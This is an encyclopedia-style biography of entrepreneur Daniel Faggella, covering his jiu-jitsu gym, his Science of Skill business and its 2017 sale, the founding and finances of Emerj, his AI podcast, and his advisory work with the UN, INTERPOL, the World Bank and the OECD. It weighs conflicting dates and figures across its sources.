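# Daniel Faggella's career: jiu-jitsu, positive psychology, Emerj and The Trajectory

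## From a jiu-jitsu gym to an online business, up to 2017

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur and interviewer who works on artificial intelligence. He founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research and publishing company that covers how businesses use AI. He later founded The Trajectory, a podcast and newsletter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He has interviewed researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and he argues that people should build advanced AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity.

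Until 2017, most of Faggella's income came from martial arts, first at a gym in a small Rhode Island town and then online. Almost everything on record about those years comes from Faggella himself, in biographies and on business podcasts. He gave most of these accounts in hindsight, and their dates and sums don't always match.

### The gym and the competition record

Brazilian jiu-jitsu is a grappling sport in which a fighter wins on points or with a hold that makes the opponent give up. In *Capacity and confidence*, Øvretveit (2020) counts it among the most popular modern offshoots of older grappling arts such as wrestling and jujutsu. Competitors in "no-gi" events fight without the traditional jacket. Fighters advance through white, blue, purple and brown belts to black, according to *Mind, Body, and Community in Brazilian Jiu-jitsu*, a Colorado College thesis.

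Faggella took up jiu-jitsu at about 17, according to Business Insider's profile *How a 28-year-old turned a hobby he picked up as a teenager*. When his teacher's studio closed, Faggella, still an undergraduate, opened his own in Wakefield, Rhode Island, with money from private lessons and a job at a local beach. It began in rented space in another gym, moved to a 500-square-foot training area and eventually occupied 2,500 square feet. The gym, Black Diamond Mixed Martial Arts, grew to about $250,000 a year in revenue, he told Mixergy, an interview series for entrepreneurs. On The SaaS Podcast, a show about subscription software companies, he said it had about 100 members when he sold it, in a town he estimated at 4,000 people.

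The town was so small that even a gym that came first in every local web search would reach few possible customers. This shaped how he did business afterwards. He learned to use marketing software to sign up a larger share of the people who inquired, keep them longer and win back those who left.

Faggella's main competitive title is a gold medal at the 2011 No-Gi Pan American championship of the International Brazilian Jiu-Jitsu Federation (IBJJF), where he fought at 130 pounds. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, lists him as "2011 national champion". The only source for his belt division is Faggella himself, who told The SaaS Podcast that he won "a national championship" as a brown belt, one rank below black. He did not name the event, but the similar wording makes it likely that he meant this one. "National champion" is a generous name for the winner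 of one division, because the federation gives a gold medal for each combination of belt, age group, sex and weight. BJJ Metrics' *IBJJF Pan No Gi 2011* counts 155 golds in 155 divisions that year, including one for Caio Terra in the adult men's black-belt light-feather class and one for Michael Musumeci Jr among juvenile blue belts in the lightest class.

He became better known for a match he fought for third place in the Expert Absolute division, open to fighters of any weight, at a North American Grappling Association (NAGA) tournament. In *Dan Faggella vs. The Giant*, he explained how he won in 12 seconds. He pretended to want to wrestle, so that the other man dropped his guard for a moment. Then he swung a leg between his opponent's legs, turned upside down and went for a knee bar, a hold that straightens the knee past its limit. The opponent blocked it by bending his knee, so Faggella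 tripped him, landed with the leg still against his chest, took hold of the toes and twisted until the man gave up. Faggella posted the video in early 2011, and about two years later it had close to 20,000 views.

The opponent was Pat Walsh, who was not yet a fighter in the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the best-known promoter of mixed martial arts, though Faggella's biographies call him one. Sherdog's *Patrick Walsh* lists two amateur bouts by the end of 2010, one won and one lost. He turned professional in September 2012 and had his first official UFC bout on 6 July 2014, more than three years after the video went up. The difference in size is better supported. Emerj's company biography, *Daniel Faggella*, puts Walsh at 220 pounds and Sherdog now lists him at 258, while Faggella gives his own weight as about 125.

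### The Penn degree

While he ran the gym, Faggella took a one-year Master of Applied Positive Psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. The university's *Applied Positive Psychology, MAPP* describes the field as the study of the strengths that let people and organizations flourish, and the degree as the first of its kind in the world. Faggella studied under Martin Seligman, the psychologist who founded the field and teaches on the program.

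The course required him to spend four or five days in Philadelphia about once a month, a drive of five to seven hours each way. He told Business Insider that he made sales calls for the gym from the road. His studies overlapped with his work at the gym because he chose to study how people acquire skills, which fits positive psychology's focus on improving what already works, and he used himself and his students as test subjects. He has said that his teachers included founders of goal-setting theory and researchers on skill in music, memory and athletics. During the course, he also paid for private lessons with world champions who weighed under 140 pounds.

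His thesis was on skill development, by his own account and the Lifeboat Foundation's. The University of Pennsylvania's *MAPP Capstone Abstracts* does not include it, but that collection has only ten of the degree's final papers, from 2010 to 2014, so the absence means little. The best guide to his thinking is a coaching method that he also named Science of Skill and used at the gym. Faggella (2021) describes it in *3 Phases to Complete Combat Sport Skill Development*. A fighter first gathers evidence on their own game from memory, observation during training and film, and has an expert do the same. They then rate their technical, physical and mental abilities as strong, neutral or weak, and ask good instructors which single area, possibly an existing strength, would speed up their progress most if it improved. For three months they work on small weekly targets, such as ten minutes of foot-lock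 repetitions, and then they assess themselves again. The advice is sensible, but Faggella offers no measurements to show that it works better than ordinary training.

Faggella's biographies differ on the subject and date of his degree. Emerj lists a master's in cognitive science, finished at the end of 2012, while the Lifeboat Foundation lists one in positive psychology, finished in 2011. The Lifeboat Foundation is right about the subject, as Business Insider also names the Master of Applied Positive Psychology. "Cognitive science", the term Faggella uses in most of his interviews, describes what he worked on within that degree.

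The date he finished at Penn is harder to establish. He finished his undergraduate studies, in psychology and kinesiology, at the University of Rhode Island in 2010, so a one-year course straight afterwards would have ended in 2011. He also told Mixergy that the gym was two and a half years old when he finished at Penn, and Business Insider called it four years old in 2013, which again suggests about 2011. But he said in the same Mixergy interview that he sold the gym about a year after leaving graduate school, and the sale was in May 2013, which suggests about 2012. The 2011 date fits more of the evidence, but all of it comes from Faggella.

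### The decision to turn to AI

Faggella says that near the end of his time at Penn he began to suspect he had picked the wrong subject. He had been studying how much a person can learn with a human brain. Machine learning was then getting some attention in universities, and he thought technology might carry intelligence, and perhaps conscious awareness, past the limits of that brain. He thought he would probably live to see this happen, some time in the next 50 years. He believed the arrival of a mind greater than any human one would matter more ethically than anything else he could think of, so he decided to devote his working life to it. He was interested in enhancing the human mind directly as well as in AI. On The SaaS Podcast he dated the decision to the end of 2011 at one point and to "maybe 2012" at another.

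Some evidence suggests that Faggella was interested in AI before he sold his company. An older biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* describes him as a speaker for his martial arts business and a writer for Sentient Potential, a website of interviews on moral philosophy, AI and biotechnology. It also credits him with a book on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and with books on how to beat larger opponents at jiu-jitsu.

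Faggella wanted to build a platform where leaders would discuss the ethics of AI, but he had, in his words, "a moral purpose, not a business model". He expected venture capitalists not to care about the purpose. In the Mixergy interview he described two ways for someone in their twenties to get to Silicon Valley: arrive broke and give a rich investor much of the company, or arrive with a million dollars and keep the company. He chose to raise the million himself. For that he needed a business that he could run from anywhere, that brought in money every month and that somebody would want to buy. The result was Science of Skill, which he has repeatedly called a "sacrificial lamb".

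He could not simply leave Wakefield, because he had employees and a five-year lease. Then part of the gym's roof collapsed under snow, after he had put his life savings into enlarging the gym and had hung the drywall himself. He told Business Insider that he came close to bankruptcy and decided he could no longer be "the slave of the snow". A podcast episode from his online years, *How to Turn Your Skill into a Full-time Blogging Lifestyle Business*, gives the collapse as the reason he needed an internet income quickly. His later interviews give a more philosophical motive, but the two are compatible, since he already wanted to leave and the collapse made it urgent. He sold the gym in May 2013 and moved to the Boston area.

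### Science of Skill

Science of Skill began as a blog that Faggella kept in graduate school, with nothing for sale. The Walsh video brought him customers. Viewers wrote to ask how to defend themselves against someone larger, which he was already teaching in seminars. Around the turn of 2013 he filmed about two hours of the material, added the training sheets he used himself and sold the package through PayPal for $40 to $50. He recalled on The SaaS Podcast that he took in about $1,200 in the first days from this and a second course on leg locks, with an email list of 200 to 350 people. In another podcast interview, EcomCrew's *How an MMA Fighter Built a Multi-Million Dollar Company Selling Digital Products*, he recalled making about $400 from the first product. Either sum was low for the hours he had put in, but the sales showed that a small, well-chosen audience would buy.

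Two or three months in, he spent two weeks calling buyers. They were mostly men of about 41 who trained once or twice a week, though he had assumed they were young, small fighters like himself. They liked his methods because they too could not count on strength. They wanted to learn leg locks, escapes and ways to finish a fight against someone bigger, so he built a paid membership around those techniques.

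Faggella deliberately chose a subscription model because of his experience with the gym, which he told the podcast Life After Business he had been able to sell only because its members paid on a recurring basis. Eventually, 80 to 85% of Science of Skill's revenue came from repeat billing. Six months after he moved, the site was making about $20,000 a month. Business Insider described this as more than the gym had made, but Faggella's own figure for the gym, $250,000 a year, is slightly higher, at about $20,800 a month. My Wife Quit Her Job's *How Dan Faggella Leveraged Email Marketing*, from the period when the jiu-jitsu site was a six-figure business, lists him as also running TechEmergence, the AI company that later became Emerj, and CLVboost, an email marketing consultancy.

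#### The failed sale

In early 2014, when the business was about 13 months old, Faggella tried to sell it, and would have been happy with $150,000 to $200,000 in cash. Revenue had reached about $45,000 a month, with a profit margin of around 24%, or some $11,000. These are among the better-supported numbers in the story, because Mixergy's host, Andrew Warner, asked for proof and received the accounts. Warner's interview with Faggella from that time, *The details you'll only care about if you're really building a business*, is accompanied by a revenue spreadsheet for 2013.

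Faggella found people willing to buy the company, but no banks willing to lend to them. In the United States, buyers of small companies often borrow the purchase price through loans backed by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency. The lenders wanted three years of tax returns, and the company had existed for only one. They were also uneasy about an internet business. A bank can sell a pizza shop's ovens if the new owner fails, but there was little to seize from a company made up of videos and a list of email addresses. Faggella remembers bankers asking about his warehouse and delivery trucks, though he had neither.

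Part of the trouble was that he wanted 90% of the price up front and wanted to leave after a month of consulting. He pointed out that a buyer who pays only 30% up front may not need bank financing, but he wanted capital for another company and didn't want to wait years for installments. So he waited for the tax returns, worked 40 hours a week on Science of Skill and another 40 on TechEmergence, and raised his minimum price to $500,000.

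#### From jiu-jitsu to self-defense

Few people practice jiu-jitsu, and in Faggella's experience they are not rich. He moved the company into self-defense, a far larger market, and kept the same sales system. At first he reached the new audience through affiliates, website owners who took a commission on each sale, sometimes as much as 85% while he tested an offer. Later he used list brokers, who arrange for the owners of large email lists to send a sponsor's message. By the time he sold the company, he was spending $35,000 to $55,000 a month on email advertising and perhaps another $10,000 to $20,000 on affiliates.

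To his surprise, many of the new customers were homesteaders, who try to live off the land, or "preppers", who stock up for disasters. Others invested in gold or had served in the military or the police. Customers asked for firearms courses, which eventually brought in about a quarter of revenue, although Faggella says he has never owned a gun. He hired experts to teach them, including trainers of police SWAT teams and Marine Corps scout snipers. He paid each of them twice their usual hourly rate for private lessons, half of it before filming. He refused to offer them a share of sales, partly because a dozen such agreements would have put off a buyer for the business.

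The company also began to sell physical products. A customer might buy a folding knife at about Amazon's price and get a 45-minute course on how to use it. Faggella's rule was to pay no more than about 60% of the selling price for each item. The main profit came from what customers bought next, and 15 to 30% of them accepted a further bundle at checkout.

Much of his other work in these years went into making the business able to run without him. He wrote down every process in a company wiki and took his name off the emails. To show a buyer steady earnings, he spoke to his bookkeeper every week and adjusted the advertising budget to keep monthly profit from falling below a set minimum (he gave $30,000 as an example). He could answer the eventual buyers' questions about individual months from memory, which he believes won them over.

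#### The 2017 sale

Faggella sold Science of Skill in February 2017 to a group from the Cleveland, Ohio, area for over $1 million. He announced the sale on 20 March in a press release, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he sat on the advisory board, reposted as *Tech Emergence Founder Dan Fagella Announces The Sale Of Science Of Skill* (2017). He told Mixergy that the price was between $1.01 million and a little over $1.02 million, with 90% paid up front and one month of consulting, the terms he had held out for since 2014. He told Life After Business that small companies seldom sell for much more than three times their yearly profit. If profit was near his floor of $30,000 a month, Science of Skill sold for about 2.8 times its yearly profit.

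He had told Business Insider that he meant to stay until annual revenue reached $4 million to $6 million, but he left when it was about $2 million or a little more. The Lifeboat Foundation gives revenue of $2 million for 2016. Monthly figures of $212,000, which Faggella recalled for the month of the sale, and $230,000, in Business Insider, would come to somewhat more over a full year. On EcomCrew he spoke of only "over a million" for 2016, but in the same conversation he put the firearms quarter of the business at half a million dollars, which implies a total of $2 million, so the lower number looks like a slip.

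Faggella also says the company made the Inc. 5000, and the Lifeboat Foundation repeats the claim, with growth of 1,100% over three years. Brookings' *High growth firms and cities in the US* describes the list as *Inc.* magazine's ranking of the independent, privately owned American companies with the fastest three-year revenue growth. The listing rests on his word and his biography, but the growth figure is plausible. Growth of 1,100% means that revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 million in 2016 implies about $167,000 in 2013, which is consistent with a site that reached $20,000 a month during that year.

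The Lifeboat Foundation lists him as founder and chief executive from January 2014 to January 2019, but a company with no sales before 2014 could not have shown three years of growth by 2016. He may have registered the business in January 2014, since he told EcomCrew that it became a limited liability company in 2013 or 2014. The end date contradicts the sale, which the Lifeboat Foundation's page puts in February 2017.

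Faggella was already living in San Francisco when the money from the sale arrived. He told Mixergy that the first transfer was more than $800,000 after broker and legal fees. He put the proceeds into TechEmergence.

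## TechEmergence, Emerj and the AI in Business podcast, 2012 to 2026

Faggella had been publishing interviews about the future of intelligence for about four years when he put that money into TechEmergence. He started soon after graduate school, while he still ran the gym. He covered transhumanism first and business later.

### Sentient Potential

The early interviews appeared on Sentient Potential. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, MA* gives the site's aim as "the most beneficial transition beyond present human potential".

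The site was running by May 2013, when Faggella published the essay *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"* on the transhumanist site Singularity Weblog. He argued that people adopt a device if it gets them something they want, however odd it looks at first. He had once been certain that nobody would want email on a phone, and four years later a phone without it confused him. He expected implants to follow the same path, with doctors first using them to restore sight or movement and healthy people later wanting them for better memories and senses. He called this "inevitable", though he had admitted earlier in the essay that nobody could be sure people would accept a merger with machines. He also thought that altering consciousness was the most ethically significant act conceivable. He proposed that experts from many fields work together to introduce the technology carefully, but he didn't propose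 any rules for it.

To find such experts, he emailed the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technology, and asked to speak to one of its members. He then did three months of interviews, which he summed up in the foundation's *Building a Better Future*. He asked everyone how people with different opinions could work together to improve the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, expected greater intelligence to overturn today's science and philosophy, and advised people not to cling to either. Soenke Ziesche, who had worked with the United Nations since 2000, worried that technologists would forget people in poor countries. The philosopher Russell Blackford wanted laws to rest on preventing harm or on some secular benefit. Faggella did not choose between these views, but he feared that people who wanted the same future would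 become enemies over how to reach it.

By then he had also written his book on the subject, *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism*, which approaches the future by way of earlier thinkers, according to its subtitle. That fits his taste in reading. He told Mixergy that he reads a lot of Emerson, Montaigne, Plutarch and Cicero.

### How TechEmergence narrowed to AI

Faggella's Lifeboat Foundation biography says he founded TechEmergence in 2012. That is more likely the year he began writing about AI, because his author note of May 2013 mentions only Sentient Potential. He told Mixergy that TechEmergence was "a full-blown site" by early 2014. The sales-data company LeadIQ gives the founding year as 2017, when he sold Science of Skill and could work on TechEmergence full-time.

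The site first covered several technologies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil write about. In Emerj's article about the company's later change of name, Faggella lists them as neurotechnology, some kinds of biotechnology, AI and some uses of virtual reality. He recalls that nobody in business cared about AI when he started in 2012. In 2014 executives began to ask what they could do with it, and his audience grew. The company eventually dropped the other technologies. VentureBeat's *Dan Fagella, TechEmergence* describes the company as a market research and company discovery platform "focused exclusively on artificial intelligence and machine learning".

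In September 2015 Faggella was still writing for Singularity Weblog, where he published *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism*, an interview with Nayef Al-Rodhan of the Geneva Center for Security Policy. He told Mixergy that he used business to "reel people in", but that his passion was ethics.

Faggella also had a commercial plan. AI then accounted for a tiny share of global IT spending, and few vendors had products that worked reliably. He wanted executives to learn about AI from his company while the subject was still confusing, so that the company would already be established when AI was part of most software.

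He decided what to publish much as he had at Science of Skill, by asking customers. New subscribers received a survey of about 20 questions after 11 days, when they had seen enough of the site to want to help. He estimated that the answers determined about 30% of what the company produced. He also interviewed AI vendors, who kept telling him that they needed to "educate the market" before anyone would buy, and he concluded that he could sell them that service.

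### The change of name

TechEmergence became Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research on 5 December 2018, according to Faggella's *We have rebranded to Emerj.com!* (2018). He had chosen the name in 2016 and bought the web address for $2,000, but Science of Skill was taking up much of his time.

In the longer article, the first reason he gave was the need for a faster website with more features. He also thought the old name had too many syllables, and people kept getting it wrong. "Tech" made the company sound like a news blog such as TechCrunch, but he wanted people to see it as a research firm. He kept "emerge" because he wanted to show leaders what was emerging before others noticed it. He spelled it "Emerj" because Emerge.com was not for sale.

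Faggella left "AI" out of the company's name and chose a .com address over a .ai one. He expected AI to become part of nearly all information technology, so that within 10 to 15 years the label would mean little. Although the company had narrowed its coverage, he also wanted to be free to cover other ways of extending intelligence, particularly neurotechnology.

### Possible, working, worth doing

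Emerj studies an industry such as banking, or a business function such as customer service, in three phases. It first collects every use of AI it can find, from vendors' products to large companies' internal projects and university research, which Faggella calls the "possibilities". In the second phase, "probabilities", it separates the uses that have already succeeded in organizations from those that are still experiments or too hard to fit into a normal business. The last phase, "plans", covers what a leader should do, such as which project to start with or whether to rebuild the company's data systems first.

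This is a useful way to think about a new technology, because a bank can't decide what to buy from a list of impressive demonstrations. The method's value depends mostly on how well Emerj judges what works, and some of the evidence about what works comes from the vendors. In 2018, a vendor's profile on the site could include case studies the vendor had submitted and interviews with its own experts.

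Emerj said it vetted the vendors it listed. A company had to sell to other businesses, employ people with real AI skills and have evidence of success with past customers. Faggella did not explain how his staff checked these things.

In the same passage he wrote that nearly 70% of the "AI companies" selling to businesses were probably not using AI at all, and that only a small portion of those that were had a working product or evidence of demand. The article contains no method, sample size, period or definition of AI for the estimate. Emerj also had an interest in a high number, since Faggella was using the figure to promote the vetted profiles. At best it is one informed observer's impression of the market in 2018. It can't be applied to 2026, when any software company can add AI to a product by paying for access to another company's model.

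### Who pays Emerj

Emerj publishes mostly for executives who might buy AI, but much of its money comes from companies that want to sell it to them. In 2018 Faggella listed its sources of income as advertising and sales leads for AI vendors and event organizers, and private market research for businesses and governments.

He had explained the advertising to Mixergy with the example of LiftIgniter, a company whose software recommended content to website visitors. LiftIgniter might pay for two detailed articles on what such software could do over the next three years. Readers would then know the company's name, whether or not they bought from it. He guessed that a campaign like this would cost about $10,000. He expected most growth to come from annual contracts, because a vendor would struggle to find 8,000 pharmaceutical executives with a serious interest in AI anywhere else. He did little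 consulting, and charged a price for it that he thought would scare clients away.

Faggella also planned a paid research service for readers, and Emerj's company page now offers individual subscriptions. Vendors remain central to its business, though. The page for the MediaGrowth Executive Summit, a publishing conference held in Chicago in April 2026, describes Emerj as a "go-to-market partner", meaning that it helps companies reach buyers, for Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, Deloitte, Hitachi and IBM, among others. LeadIQ estimated that Emerj had about 34 employees in October 2025 and yearly revenue of between $1 million and $10 million.

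Emerj's biography of Faggella calls him "an unbiased voice" on AI in industry and society, which is too strong a description of a publisher who takes money from sponsors. In the Mixergy interview, he defended the business model by saying that sponsors paid to educate readers, not to push products at them. His writers interviewed a sponsor's technical staff and avoided its marketers, and each article named the sponsor. These are reasonable precautions, and they let readers allow for the sponsor's interest. But money still affects how much coverage each company gets, and a publisher with annual contracts has a reason not to tell readers that a client's product is poor.

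### The AI in Business podcast

Faggella's podcast began in 2013, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and its name has changed with the company's focus. An early name, the TechEmergence Podcast, appears in the address of its page on iVoox, a podcast directory, along with a truncated subtitle, "Innovation at the Intersect". Another directory's address for Emerj's *Introducing 'The Trajectory'* includes the name "Artificial Intelligence in Industry with Dan Faggella". The podcast is now called AI in Business.

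The podcast's guests have included the head of core machine learning at Facebook, a former head of AI at the bank HSBC and the head of AI at the defense contractor Raytheon. Russell and Bengio have also appeared. Bengio returned in March 2024, after nearly a decade, to explain why he had changed his mind about the implications of AGI (Emerj, 2024).

The audience figures all come from Emerj or from Faggella's biographies:

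| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| "Tens of thousands" of businesspeople listening each week | Emerj's undated biography of Faggella |
| Over 3 million downloads in total, across several shows | Emerj's company page, November 2024 |
| Over 6 million downloads of AI in Business since 2013 | Lifeboat Foundation, March 2026 |
| Over 1.5 million readers and listeners a year, for all of Emerj | Lifeboat Foundation, March 2026 |

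If both download totals were up to date, the podcast gained at least 3 million downloads in about 16 months, or roughly 43,000 a week. That is consistent with "tens of thousands" of weekly listeners. But the show would then have had as many downloads in those 16 months as in the previous 11 years, so the 2024 figure may have been out of date.

A May 2026 listing of Emerj's *The AI in Business Podcast* included notes for 25 consecutive episodes, 19 of which had a sponsor. In 16 of those, the sponsor was a guest's own company, and in the other three, a vendor sponsored an interview with someone from another company. Akur8, for example, which sells pricing software to insurers, sponsored a conversation with an insurance executive about how slowly insurers update their prices. The six unsponsored episodes mostly had guests from companies that use AI in their own operations, such as Walmart and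 Amgen, and none had an executive from a software vendor.

Emerj discloses the sponsor each time, but a listener who wants to compare products will mainly hear from vendors that paid.

### Polls of AI researchers

Alongside its business coverage, the company kept asking researchers about the distant future, much as Faggella had done for Sentient Potential. For a poll he dates to 2015, the staff spent five months surveying and interviewing 33 AI researchers. Some were past guests with doctorates in computer science, and others well-known figures in AGI research. According to Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?*, the staff asked them when they believed, with 90% confidence, that AI would be capable of "self-aware consciousness". Eight of the 33 chose the date range 2036 to 2060 from the options given, as Faggella reported in Emerj's *Conscious AI*.

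The poll is more useful as a collection of opinions than as a measure of what the field believed. The company picked people it already knew or who were prominent in AGI research, and these people are probably more willing than most computer scientists to take machine consciousness seriously. The question is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks conscious machines are more likely than not by 2040 might give a much later date for 90% confidence. In *Conscious AI*, Faggella describes the question differently, as being about machines that are self-aware "in the same way that animals are today", which is a weaker standard than many people would use for self-aware consciousness.

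Emerj later interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates, nearly all of them in AI, about the "singularity". Its *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* defines this as a hypothetical event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. In *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, the company acknowledged that most of its work had been on the short-term effects of AI in business, and said it wanted to apply the same kind of analysis to the coming decades.

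### The long-term mission

Faggella explained the purpose of such surveys in the 2018 article about the renaming. He expected that within 30 to 60 years AI would remake human experience, produce posthuman intelligence (minds that rival or far exceed our own), or do both. Emerj existed to get people talking about this. He called that conversation "the cause" and the company its "vehicle", and summed up the priorities as "Cause first, business model second".

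He listed the questions he wanted leaders to discuss. How could they prevent an arms race between the most powerful countries and companies? Which decisions in business and government should people hand over entirely to machines? What rights would an AI have if it were clearly more intelligent than a human? Should people keep AI as a tool forever, or gradually let it develop beyond their understanding, even if that left humanity behind? He called the last one "the species dominance question".

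Faggella argued that a market research firm was a good place to discuss the end of human dominance because it could reach executives and officials. They decide how organizations use AI and how governments regulate it, so anyone who wants to influence the long-term outcome has to reach them. He expected them to come for practical advice and some to take an interest in the larger questions. He admitted that only a handful of his readers were thinking about posthuman intelligence in 2018, and he promised that practical coverage would remain the main business. Its core subjects were to be healthcare, finance, and government and defense.

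Practical coverage remained the main business. The 25 podcast episodes from the 2026 listing deal with subjects such as tax documents, call centers and supply chains, and none is about posthuman intelligence. The company had given Faggella an income, an audience and access to researchers, but he used a separate channel, The Trajectory, to discuss AGI at length. Emerj announced that channel in March 2024.

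### The change of role in 2025

Faggella seems to have stopped running Emerj in 2025. His Lifeboat Foundation biography, as of March 2026, lists him as chief executive and head of research from 2018 to 2025. It lists his current roles as founder and strategic adviser, and also uses the title "Founder Emeritus". He still advises the company's leaders and works with its large marketing clients. The biography does not include the month of the change, the reason for it or a successor's name.

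Other pages contradict it. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, still listed him as chief executive in January 2026. The MediaGrowth Executive Summit called him founder and head of research that April. Emerj's own company page, also in April, listed him as "CEO & Head of Research", responsible for the company's "overall direction and strategy". Four of the 25 podcast episodes name him as host, and their notes give him the same title.

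The Lifeboat Foundation's account is probably right, because it gives an end date and a new title, and Emerj's page looks out of date. The page's leadership list omits Matthew DeMello, the editorial director, who hosts several of the same 25 episodes. But the page names no other chief executive, so it is unclear who runs the company now.

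## Speaking and advisory work for international bodies

Between July 2018 and July 2019, Faggella explained AI to diplomats, police and health officials. According to his biography at the Lifeboat Foundation, the United Nations, INTERPOL, the World Bank and the OECD "regularly" call upon him. The UN and INTERPOL invited him to particular events, and the World Bank commissioned research from his company. The OECD, an organization of 38 countries that works on economic and social policy, included him in a standing expert group.

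INTERPOL and the OECD both name him in their own records. The evidence for his UN and World Bank work comes from his company.

### The United Nations in Geneva and New York

On 16 August 2018, Faggella sat on a panel at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where governments negotiate arms control. He explains in *Emerj CEO Spoke at the Conference on Disarmament at the United Nations* that Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics and governance of AI, introduced him to Anja Kaspersen of the UN's disarmament office. Kaspersen wanted someone from industry to tell diplomats what AI startups could do. The other panelists included technologists from the Red Cross and specialists in autonomous weapons.

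Delegates asked him what AI could already do, why organizations struggled to keep AI staff, and how armed forces might use machine vision. Much of the session was introductory because few delegates knew the basic concepts. Faggella thought policymakers were far behind executives in banking and pharmaceuticals. He guessed that this was because executives could see machine learning affecting their competitors' profits, while officials had no similar incentive to learn about it.

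The UN's records are consistent with his account but don't confirm it. At a June 2019 session, the Belarusian ambassador recalled that experts had discussed the weaponization of AI at the Conference the year before (UN Geneva, 2019). The UN's summary of the session does not name those experts.

His appearance in New York is easier to check. On 2 April 2019, the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) held a meeting at UN headquarters on AI, robotics, crime and terrorism. INTERPOL and the UN missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates co-hosted it, and 150 people attended, according to UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019).

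By Emerj's account, Irakli Beridze, who led UNICRI's work on AI, asked the company to demonstrate deepfakes (fabricated but realistic audio or video). The staff took a one-minute video of UNICRI's director, Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, talking about deepfakes and replaced some of the words with "pineapple pizza". They also put Bartsiotas's face on a model's head. The audience laughed, then watched a second video about what the technology could mean for the police.

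Emerj places the demonstration 1 hour and 7 minutes into the UN's recording, seven minutes before the next panel. UNICRI did not list the company among the panelists' organizations in its advance notice of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019), or in the list it published afterwards. That is weak evidence against Faggella's account, because the later list is incomplete and he was giving a demonstration rather than sitting on a panel.

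### INTERPOL World 2019

According to Emerj (2019), Anita Hazenberg, director of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre, asked Faggella to speak at INTERPOL World after seeing the New York demonstration. The security event was held in Singapore from 2 to 4 July 2019. Emerj says he had also spoken at the first UN–INTERPOL meeting on AI, in Singapore a year earlier. UNICRI (2019) confirms that the meeting took place in July 2018 but does not name him.

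The 2019 talk is the best documented of his engagements. The final report by INTERPOL (2019) lists him as one of three speakers in a session on deepfakes, with a cybercrime researcher from Germany's federal police and the head of a technology company. The session was one of 32 "co-creation labs", small sessions in which police, companies and academics worked together on a policing problem. The labs drew 656 people from 52 countries. Faggella was not among the event's three keynote speakers.

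The deepfakes session produced three recommendations: keep the public informed about the threat, develop guidelines and tools for checking sources, and find a way to tag deepfakes as they appear. In his own talk, "AI, Programmatically Generated Content, and Power", Faggella suggested that governments might try to control what people experience online so that neither rival countries nor large technology companies could challenge them. INTERPOL's summary of the session omits this suggestion and covers only fraud, false recordings and ways to fool face and fingerprint scanners.

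### Research for the World Bank

The World Bank work came through TechEmergence's mailing list. A Decision and Delivery Science Lead at the bank in Washington had subscribed for two years. When she needed research on what AI could do for low- and middle-income countries, she went to Faggella's company. Its staff interviewed about 20 people with doctorates in AI and a background in healthcare. Faggella then presented the results to health and technology officials in Romania, Thailand and South Africa, at events on 10 September, 24 September and 1 October 2018.

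He also ran workshops in which delegates picked a possible use of AI and worked out what data it would need. He reported that many clinics in Kenya and Zimbabwe still kept paper records, so experimental AI made little sense there. None of the people interviewed had a step-by-step plan for building a national health data system, and in his view no country had mastered the problem. But the interviewees advised governments to avoid closed systems that could not work with newer tools, and to write privacy rules that still let researchers use the data.

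### The OECD and its expert group on AI futures

Faggella's connection with the OECD has lasted longer. Emerj (2023) traces it to his 2019 keynote at a symposium on AI in the life sciences. In early 2020 he attended the launch of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and interviewed officials there for his podcast. He returned in March 2023 for a panel on AI security at an OECD forum in Paris. He seems to have moderated it, since Emerj describes him questioning the other panelists and running the audience discussion. ChatGPT was not on the agenda but came up. Some panelists wanted rules for such systems soon, and others wanted to wait until their effects on work were clearer.

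Faggella advises the OECD as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures, according to his OECD.AI profile. In a July 2023 concept note, the OECD (2023) described the group's task as helping governments prepare for future developments in AI, including AGI. The group considers what milestones to expect, what benefits and harms might follow, and which policies would help. Its first co-chairs were Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German government.

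The group belongs to ONE AI, a wider network that informally advises the OECD's official working party on AI. The group has no power to make policy. The plan was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, mostly online.

The co-chairs and OECD staff spent several months assembling the group. According to the OECD's announcement, they wanted a mix of countries, professions and opinions about AI. They drew members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Faggella's membership therefore shows that the organizers thought he would add to that mix, but it doesn't mean that the OECD or its member countries endorse his views.

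The OECD planned to publish a summary of every meeting, a survey of existing research and a final report with policy recommendations. Members spent the first meeting on introductions and on what the group should try to achieve, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) reports that in September 2023 they discussed early results from a questionnaire about the future benefits and risks of AI and possible solutions. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the summaries can't show what Faggella contributed.

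The Lifeboat Foundation's biography says Faggella has been in the OECD's AI Futures group "since 2019" and from its beginning, but that date is wrong because the OECD created the group in 2023. He can't have joined ONE AI in 2019 either, because the OECD formed that network in 2020. He is most likely counting from his 2019 keynote. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) gives a different date, saying he joined the OECD's AI expert group in 2018, a year before the keynote that Emerj elsewhere calls his first work with the organization.

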